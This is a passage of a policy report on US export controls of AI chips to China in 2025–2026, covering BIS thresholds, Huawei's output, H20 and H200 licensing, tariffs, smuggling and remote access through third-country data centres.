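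BIS chose these criteria because companies can check them. A foundry knows which process it is using and can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process fits per square millimetre. The limit applies to the finished package, so a package containing two dies of 20 billion transistors each counts as 40 billion.

Transistor count is only a rough guide to performance, though. The H100 has 80 billion transistors. A chip of the same design with just under 30 billion would have a TPP of up to 5,900 and the same performance density of 19.4, which would put it in the upper tier. The chip would still legally need a licence, because the attestation removes only the presumption. But the foundry could attest truthfully to the transistor count without learning that the chip was controlled.

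### What changed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule mainly deals with data centres, but it also removed both attestation routes for many designers. The routes no longer apply if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to a Korean newspaper report (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). Foundries can now make advanced chips for these designers without a licence only if the designers themselves are approved or authorised.

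According to 이, the change is meant to stop Chinese-owned companies in Southeast Asia from splitting AI chips into pieces below the transistor limit and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. It also affects honest customers, since small design companies without approved status used these routes the most. Korean industry has reason to worry about lost orders, because six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean.

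The new rule may also affect Chinese phone chips. Patel and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that Xiaomi had its phone processors made at TSMC, which left more of SMIC's capacity for Huawei. Previously, an approved packaging company could vouch for such small chips. Now BIS presumes that they are AI chips, and a company with a Chinese parent can't become an approved designer. If BIS grants few licences, companies like Xiaomi may have to compete with Huawei for capacity at SMIC.

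Designers in trusted countries were originally to count as authorised, without applying for approval, until April 13, 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to December 31. After that, a designer has to apply for approval and counts as authorised for only 180 days while BIS decides.

### Huawei's chips and Cambricon's

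Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has 80% of the H200's TPP, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Its successor, the Ascend 950, performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a lower TPP of 8,000. It comes in two versions with different memory.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
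| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 80 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia B300 | 56,000 | 288 | 8,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,700 | 128 | 3,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 | 1,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 | 4,000 |

McGuire takes the lower TPP as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips. Epoch AI points more specifically to die size. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by TSMC, while the 950 has two of about 400 and depends much more on SMIC. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, for example, about 26% of the larger dies would be flawless, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. The 950 has about as much TPP per square millimetre as the 910C, which fits this explanation. Huawei seems to have accepted lower performance per chip to get more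 working chips.

The two versions of the 950 are also a response to the shortage of HBM. The 950PR, with the slower memory, is meant for reading prompts. The 950DT, planned for the last quarter of 2026, uses the scarce HBM and is better at writing answers.

The 950PR is faster than the H20 at reading prompts but slower at writing responses. With the model of 70 billion weights from the previous section, it could read a prompt of 10,000 tokens in 1.4 seconds, compared with 4.7 for the H20. But it could write at most 23 tokens per second for a single user, compared with the H20's 57. A Chinese company that owns both could use the 950PR to read prompts and the H20 to write responses.

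In practice, Huawei's chips are further behind Nvidia's than the table suggests. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as the H100, although it has 80% of the TPP. Geopolitical Monitor puts its performance at only 40% of the H100's. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so programs leave more of the chip idle. Patel and colleagues report that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

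Other Chinese companies, including Cambricon and Moore Threads, make AI chips. Cambricon's best chip in 2025, the Siyuan 590, had about 80% of the A100's performance, or a TPP of about 4,000. ByteDance is a major Cambricon customer. McGuire calculates that the 300,000 chips Cambricon hoped to sell in 2026 would add only 12% to his high estimate of Huawei's output for 2025.

### Linking hundreds of weaker chips

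Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks so closely that programs can treat them as one computer. Nvidia's comparable NVL72 links 72 chips in a single rack. A large linked group is especially useful for models like DeepSeek-V3, because less of the models' traffic has to cross the network between servers.

Huawei's CloudMatrix uses more electricity for each operation than Nvidia's NVL72 with GB200 chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix performs 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and draws 559 kilowatts. The NVL72 performs 180,000 trillion and draws 145 kilowatts. Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast but needs 3.9 times as much power, or 2.3 times as much for each operation.

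A Chinese buyer can probably afford the extra electricity. For the same amount of computing, the CloudMatrix uses about 317 kilowatts more than Nvidia's systems would, which costs around $220,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is about 3% of the price of its 384 chips, which would cost $7.7 million at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT.

The number of chips is a more serious limit. Huawei needs about 3.2 times as many chips as Nvidia for the same performance. Each 910C takes eight stacks of HBM, and a CloudMatrix contains about 3,000 stacks in total. The 2 million stacks that Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT in 2026 would be enough for about 650 CloudMatrix systems. McGuire expects Nvidia to make almost 300,000 of its racks by 2027.

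Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links 8,192 Ascend 950s, but its TPP equals that of only about 1,170 B300s, which would fit in 17 of Nvidia's racks.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei does not publish its output, and estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000.

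McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's total computing power by multiplying the number of chips by their TPP, using the companies' published plans. His best-known result is that Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These percentages come from his high estimate, which deliberately assumes twice as many chips as his central one.

| Estimate | Huawei chips, 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
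|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, central | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | Under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| McGuire, high | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 5%, then 4%, then 2% |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM only | – | – |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – | Under 4% in 2026 |

Epoch AI instead based its estimate for 2026 on the memory. It counted 750,000 950PRs with slower memory, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM, or 1.5 million chips in total. The Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number. By the TPPs in the table above, Epoch AI's mix equals about 880,000 H100s, which matches the total it gives. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s.

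The newer estimates suggest that McGuire's central case was too low. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 matches the number he called aggressive, and its figure for 2026 is halfway between his two cases. Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's changes little, since it is only 6% even at the most optimistic end of Epoch AI's range.

TPP somewhat overstates Nvidia's lead for buyers who don't use 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, the B300 is 4.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950, rather than the seven times that TPP suggests. But TPP also leaves out Nvidia's better software, which adds to its lead.

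### Whether the gap is closing

The best evidence that China is catching up comes from memory chips. CXMT's share of the world market for ordinary working memory rose from about 5% in 2024 to 8% at the end of 2025, according to Geopolitical Monitor, and its production grew by 68% in a year. Patel and colleagues think CXMT could make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half its capacity, once it has the tools to convert its production lines. They say it could still buy some of the most important tools from Japanese suppliers.

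Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Chinese production to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from almost threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives a total advantage of about 210-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. If Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, its computing power would therefore rise from about 0.5% of Nvidia's to only about 1%.

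When AI models generate answers, the amount of HBM is often a better measure of capacity than TPP. An 11-fold gap in HBM would give China about 9% of Nvidia's capacity for this work in 2028, up from a little over 1%, if Chinese HBM were as fast per gigabyte. Price also matters less for this work. Epoch AI assumes that a B300 costs $40,000, twice as much as a 950DT. The B300 also has twice the memory bandwidth, so both offer the same bandwidth per dollar.

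For training, the gap between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's is widening. Export controls on manufacturing equipment keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, and its best process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the one Nvidia will use for its next chips. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in late 2027 and again in 2028, mostly by putting more silicon into each package, but Nvidia is doing the same with better silicon. McGuire and Epoch AI both expect Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027.

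Huawei's longer-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of logic to fit in more transistors. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to ship its own stacked logic.

Nvidia's worldwide output is also a high standard for judging substitutes. The Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 have about six times the total processing performance of the million H20s sold in 2024. Chinese companies can therefore already get more computing power for training from Huawei than they did from the chip Nvidia designed for them, although about a third of the Ascends still depend on foreign memory.

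## From the H20 ban to licensed H200 sales, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20, the best AI chip Nvidia could still sell to China. Nine months later it allowed licensed sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's processing performance. Chinese buyers received only a small part of the H200s that Washington approved, mostly because Beijing held up the imports.

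### The April 2025 letter

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20. It did this without changing 3A090, using its power to require a licence from a single company for a particular product, as it had done with the A100 and H100 in August 2022. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It applied to exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, to other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies whose parent is based in any of these places. Fortune (2025) reported that AMD's MI308 also needed a licence.

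The October 2023 thresholds did not cover memory and interconnect bandwidth, the two properties that Nvidia left at full strength in the H20. The letter covered both but gave no numerical limits. A chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second needed a licence. A designer could only guess whether "combination" included a chip with slightly slower memory and slightly faster links. That uncertainty made it risky to build another chip just below the limit, which is roughly what Raimondo had wanted in 2023.

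The US government said it restricted H20 sales because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A policy group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* thought this had already happened at Tencent, probably in violation of the existing supercomputer control.

Nvidia first expected to write off up to $5.5 billion for H20s and parts it could no longer use. In its results for the quarter, Nvidia (2025) put the charge at $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the letter arrived, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. These add up to $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion in Chinese orders that IFP had described. The write-off was so large because Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China, and customers elsewhere could buy better chips.

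### The July reversal and the 15% share

The ban lasted about three months. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration quietly reversed it in July 2025 and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to keep them dependent on American technology, while holding back its best chips. He also linked the decision to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

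In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China, as The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* recounts. The legal basis was weak, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act does not let the government charge for considering a licence application. Critics also objected that the payment would not reduce any danger an H20 poses in a Chinese supercomputer.

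### Beijing's first objections

The arrangement brought in almost nothing because the Chinese government turned against the chip. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including the risk that someone could track the chip or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In the following weeks, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying H20s, especially for government work. In September, the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

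Nvidia reported no H20 sales to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July 2025 and about $50 million of H20 sales in the next quarter. The government's 15% share of $50 million would be $7.5 million.

Within five months, the US government had banned the H20, allowed it again and asked for a share of the revenue. Chinese companies that planned their data centres around the chip had to expect another change. The back-door accusation may have been a pretext, but there was a real risk that Washington would cut off supplies, which gave Beijing a good argument for buying Huawei's chips even if they were worse.

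### The B30A

Nvidia meanwhile wanted to sell China the B30A, a chip from its newer Blackwell generation. According to press reports in August 2025, the B30A would have one die instead of the B300's two, and about half the B300's computing power. President Trump said that month he might allow a Blackwell chip with its performance reduced by 30% to 50%.

The B30A, half of a B300, would still have been a very good chip. It would have had a TPP of about 28,000, 12 times the H20's and 1.8 times the H200's, and memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second. A buyer who wanted the performance of a B300 could have connected two B30As. That would have required more servers and links, but this is a small burden compared with buying almost seven H20s to replace one H100.

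The White House did not approve the B30A and reportedly told other agencies in November 2025 that it would not. The compromise was the H200, a 2024 chip from the older Hopper generation.

### A 25% fee on a chip made in Taiwan

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that "25% will be paid to the United States of America". AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the decision followed a summit with President Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

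This time, the government collected the money through an import tariff. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) contains the presidential proclamation of January 14, 2026 that introduced it. The arrangement works in three steps:

1. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. The new licensing policy covers only exports from the United States, so Nvidia can't use it to ship directly from Taiwan to China.
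2. Nvidia brings the chip into the United States and pays 25% of its value. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses, but has no exemption for chips on their way to China.
3. A laboratory tests a sample of the chips, and Nvidia exports the shipment. Importers can often get a duty refunded when they send goods abroad again, but the proclamation rules that out.

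The duty has the same effect as an export tax, but Nvidia pays it when the chips enter the United States. The need to route them through the country also helps explain the testing requirement. Nobody seriously doubted the specifications of the H200, which Nvidia had sold around the world for more than a year, but a test in the United States requires Nvidia to bring the chips there.

### The January 2026 rule

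The Bureau of Industry and Security published its part of the arrangement on January 15. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips at or above either limit still face a presumption of denial. The bandwidth figure includes all the chip's working memory, inside or outside the package, so a designer can't get under the limit by moving some of the memory out of the package. A manufacturer that leaves a memory connection out of this figure has to count it as interconnect bandwidth.

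The applicant also has to meet these conditions:

- American customers first: exports to China must not delay any order from a US customer for the company's advanced chips, or take foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.
- Volume: the total TPP exported to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States since it went on sale there.
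- Users: no military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons user may receive the chips or work with them remotely. The same applies to companies on the Entity List.
- Customer screening: the buyer must describe how it checks its own customers, and the applicant must list intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- Trained models: a buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.
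- Physical security: the applicant must describe how the buyer protects the site.
- Testing: an American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must confirm the specifications before each shipment leaves. It may test a sample that it chooses itself.

Meeting all of them does not guarantee a licence. It only gets the application a case-by-case review.

The volume cap is less strict than it first appears, because it counts past US sales. If Nvidia had shipped 1.5 million H200s to American customers since 2024, it could send 750,000 to China, even if Americans had since moved on to newer chips. But unlike the 2022 and 2023 rules, the cap prevents Nvidia from getting a licence by this route for a chip designed only for China, as the H20 was. Such a chip would have no US sales, so its cap would be zero however weak it was.

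The rules for Chinese companies abroad are odder. If ByteDance applies for H200s for a data centre in Beijing, it gets a case-by-case review, but if it applies for the same chips for a site in Malaysia, it faces a presumption of denial. The opposite would be easier to understand, since US officials usually worry more about chips inside China, where they can't inspect them.

### Limits drawn around two products

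BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify, and officials almost certainly based the limits on those two. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% below the limit of 21,000. Its memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second is 8% below the bandwidth limit.

The tariff's limits fit them even more closely. It applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200. It also applies to chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second, which includes the MI325X. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* names both chips as targets.

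| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the limits for case-by-case review? | Within a tariff band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Half a B300 (B30A) | about 28,000 | 4,000 | No | No |
| Nvidia B300 | 56,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

The bands are so narrow that the H100 falls outside them because its memory is too slow. Even the plug-in card version of the H200 falls outside, with a TPP of about 13,400 according to its data sheet, so Nvidia might avoid the 25% by sending plug-in cards to China.

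In 2026 officials set limits to fit a chip the president had chosen, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia had designed chips to fit limits that BIS had set. In one sense the new approach removes the problem of close substitutes, since Nvidia doesn't have to modify the H200 to make it legal. But the earlier thresholds were at least based on a judgement about what China should not be able to do, while the new ones are based on which products were on sale and offer no guidance for the next decision. The H200 had less than a third of the B300's TPP when BIS published the rule. Once Blackwell chips are equally far behind Nvidia's best, Nvidia can make the same argument for selling them.

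### The case for the sales and the case against

BIS said the change was needed to preserve American leadership in AI, and that the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and protect the supply of chips to American users. Huang had argued for years, on commercial grounds, that the United States should not give up the Chinese market, and in April 2026 he called doing so "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Officials had also reportedly concluded that the H200 would give China little it did not have, because Huawei's large systems already matched Nvidia's.

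A CloudMatrix does outperform an Nvidia rack, but Huawei can't get enough memory to build many, so that last point holds for a single system but not for China's overall supply.

Technopolis News describes the opponents as China hawks who wanted to deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power. Their case against the H200 is much stronger than the case against the H20 was. The H200 has only 20% more memory bandwidth than the H20, so the two are fairly close at generating answers. But repeating DeepSeek's training run would take about 2,050 H200s, compared with 13,700 H20s. The main achievement of the October 2023 rule was to make training expensive, and selling the H200 to China undoes most of that.

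By May 2026, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 in total. Epoch AI expected Huawei's production for the year to equal about 880,000 H100s. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, so the approved sales could have added about 85% to Huawei's supply, before counting Nvidia's better software.

Two of the conditions are also hard to check. GAO found in 1998 that exporters struggled to tell military from civilian buyers in China, and the January rule relies heavily on what the Chinese buyer reports about its own customers. IFP's objection to the H20, that chips for China take up capacity other buyers could use, also applies to the promise about foundry capacity. An H200 contains about half as much advanced silicon as a B300.

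### Two governments, one shipment

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about two million H200s by January 2026, according to The Next Web, but Chinese customs blocked the first ones. About two weeks later, Beijing allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 between them, according to Reuters' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say*.

A US national security review then held up the licences, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters in *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026). Chinese customers were not placing orders until they knew whether they would get the chips and on what terms.

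By the time Washington approved the buyers in May, Beijing had reversed its position again. Quartz (2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com among the buyers, and Lenovo and Foxconn as distributors. No chips had shipped. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* explains that Beijing had told technology companies to pause their orders, and that China's State Council was reviewing the supply chain to reduce dependence on US chips. Lutnick said the Chinese government was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry".

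His explanation is plausible, since each H200 that Alibaba buys takes an order away from Huawei or Cambricon. If he is right, Beijing limited the sales because it thought they would keep China dependent on Nvidia, and Washington allowed them partly for the same reason.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He said a "very small quantity" had gone to mainland China and Hong Kong combined (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

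The first sizeable deliveries came that summer. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, published in August, cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 chips each. China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve every purchase. It wanted companies to keep most of their H200s off the mainland, preferably in Hong Kong. It is unclear whether the first 20,000 went to the mainland. Tom's Hardware says they did, but The Next Web, working from the same report, doubts it.

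Hong Kong was almost the only place that suited both governments. US export controls treat it as part of China, so a Chinese company could apply for chips there without the presumption of denial that applies to its sites in other countries. It suited the Chinese government because it is outside the mainland's customs border, but engineers in Shenzhen or Beijing can still use the chips over a network.

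But Hong Kong can't power large numbers of H200s, as Tom's Hardware points out. By November, about 600,000 of the chips were in storage there because Beijing had not yet allowed them into the mainland. Each draws up to 700 watts, so running them all would take up to 420 megawatts, and servers and cooling would add considerably more.

### $2.4 billion, then nothing

On November 17, 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25. She said it had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its forecast.

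Nvidia did not give the number of chips, but at an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for about 96,000. This fits AsiaOne's report that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months. It also suggests that Nvidia had not booked most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong as sales, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each.

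China received roughly an eighth of the 750,000 chips that Washington had been willing to license, and about a twentieth of what Chinese companies had reportedly ordered. The licensed sales were 2.2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data-centre products in the same quarter.

The licensed sales mattered more to the buyers. Over a few months in early 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, or about 377,000 chips at $12,200 each. The 96,000 H200s cost about half as much in total but have 1.7 times the total processing performance. If these estimates are right, one quarter of licensed sales gave Chinese companies more computing power for training than the last months of unrestricted H20 sales, even with Beijing holding most of the chips back.

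Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Technopolis News notes that new US export rules had come out the day before, and that Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. Harvey Jones, the new chair of the board, said "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Politics in Washington may therefore have played a part, but Beijing's limits would have been reason enough, since Nvidia had little cause to add to the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong.

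The H200s in storage are worth more to Nvidia than the H20s it wrote off in 2025, because the H200 is a standard product that companies in other countries also use. But everyone else loses out on the silicon used to make them. Nvidia could have used the same amount to make roughly 300,000 B300s, which together would have had almost 1.8 times the processing performance of the stored H200s.

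## Controls on who uses the chips, up to the November 2026 rule

While Washington and Beijing were delaying H200 sales, Chinese companies were already using large numbers of American chips they could not legally import. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Lower thresholds would not have changed that, because smuggled B300s already far exceed every limit in 3A090 and rented ones stay outside China.

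BIS has responded with controls based on who uses the chips, applying them to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in 2023 and to foreign data centres with Chinese customers in 2026.

### Subsidiaries and the headquarters test

Under the October 2022 rule, whether an exporter needed a licence depended on where the chip was going. Sending A100s to Shanghai required one, but sending them to Singapore did not, even if the buyer in Singapore belonged to a company in Shanghai. These purchases were legal and looked like any other sale to Singapore, so trade figures do not show how many chips Chinese companies bought this way.

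In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a headquarters test, which took effect that November. An exporter now needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) has its headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. If a company in Beijing owns a Singaporean holding company that owns a Malaysian company, the exporter has to treat the Malaysian company as Chinese.

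The test is fairly easy to apply, because company registers usually show who owns a buyer and the exporter does not have to guess what the buyer will do. But a company can have close ties to China without a Chinese parent. The test also does not cover the buyer's customers, so a Malaysian-owned data centre could rent all its H100s to Alibaba.

### Smuggling

Smuggling became more attractive after October 2023, when BIS banned the A800 and H800. The think tank CNAS (2025) published an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they had almost as much processing performance as the million H20s Nvidia sold legally that year, while 10,000 H100s would have had about 7% as much. Smuggling could therefore have been anything from a minor source of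 American chips for training to the main one.

Trade statistics suggest that smuggling through Malaysia was substantial. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for 80,000 chips. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

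According to Epoch AI, nobody knows well how much smuggling goes undetected or how many of the chips reported missing ended up in China. Court cases and press investigations can't settle either question, because they cover only the shipments that somebody noticed.

### Renting

Renting computing power over a network was legal because export controls did not apply to it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026) explains that BIS had decided this in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014. BIS reasoned that no goods, software or technical knowledge leave the data centre, because the customer sends in a task and gets back the result.

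That makes less sense for AI than it did when companies rented a few processors to run a website, because renting chips can now produce a finished model. A Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia can copy the weights to Beijing and keep the model without the chips.

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese companies would have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is slightly more than everything Huawei was expected to make that year, and about ten times the number of H200s that Nvidia sold to China under licence.

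A December 2026 report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, distinguishes six routes by which China gets AI computing power. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives some of the report's results. Most of China's remote access is to data centres in third countries, and about 13% is to data centres in the United States. ByteDance has the largest share of the access in the United States, and the report expects it to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026.

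These figures roughly agree with the estimate of 1 million. At 8-bit precision, a B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so 60,000 B300s equal 138,000 H100s. If that is most of the American 13%, the total is a little over 1 million. But the report's range for ByteDance is 10,000 to 200,000 chips, so the agreement may be partly luck.

| Channel | Central estimate | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
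| Smuggling, 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | CNAS |
| Servers missing from Malaysia's records, 2024–25 | $3.2 billion | – | Juniewicz |
| All remote access, 2026 | 1 million H100 equivalents | – | ServerNews |
| ByteDance's rentals in the United States, end of 2026 | 60,000 Blackwell equivalents | 10,000 to 200,000 | Rogelberg |
| Smuggling and remote access together | Almost half of China's AI computing power | – | Grunewald |

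### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to limit how many chips each country could get. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy almost freely. China and other arms-embargoed countries remained cut off. Most other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, each got a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027.

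That is about 50,000 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,832), or 14,000 B300s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the quota, and data-centre companies that met security standards could apply to buy more. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models (trained with more than 10²⁶ operations).

A quota limits smuggling and renting without requiring anyone to prove who the final user is. If only 50,000 H100s can enter Malaysia, Chinese companies can't rent 100,000 there. But honest buyers share the same quota. A quota fixed in TPP also becomes outdated, as the MTOPS limits did, because each chip in a new generation uses up more of it.

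Chipmakers and foreign governments protested. The industry association SIA (2025) objected that the rule imposed worldwide licensing and quotas on "a vast array of mainstream computing products", regardless of the cluster's size or purpose. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

The rule stayed in the regulations for the 18 months it took to replace it, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure which parts still applied. Congress was separately working on the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access directly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an earlier version stalled in the Senate, and a revised one passed the House with bipartisan support.

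BIS issued guidance in May 2026 on how the headquarters test applies to subsidiaries. Guidance can't extend an existing rule, so Chinese companies could still rent chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August, US officials were mapping how they did so. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to how much developers could do with rented chips.

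### Megaspeed

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. At $40,000 per chip, that is about 115,000 chips, more than twice the number of H100s that Singapore's basic quota under the Diffusion Rule would have allowed.

If Megaspeed had no Chinese parent, the purchases and the rentals were legal. US officials suspect that it also passed chips on to China, which would have been illegal. Press reports give different amounts because they measure different things. Rogelberg reports suspicions about at least $7.5 billion of chips, while Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with only some of the chips possibly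 going to China. The Justice Department has taken over the investigation of these allegations from the Commerce Department.

The scandal reached Nvidia's leadership in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after admitting a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He returned later that month. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may explain the rule's timing, but officials had been studying remote access since at least August.

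The new rule would have covered Megaspeed's rentals whether or not the suspicions are true, because Megaspeed's customer Alibaba has its headquarters in China. Without the rule, prosecutors would have to prove that chips crossed a border or that Megaspeed was secretly Chinese.

### How the November 2026 rule works

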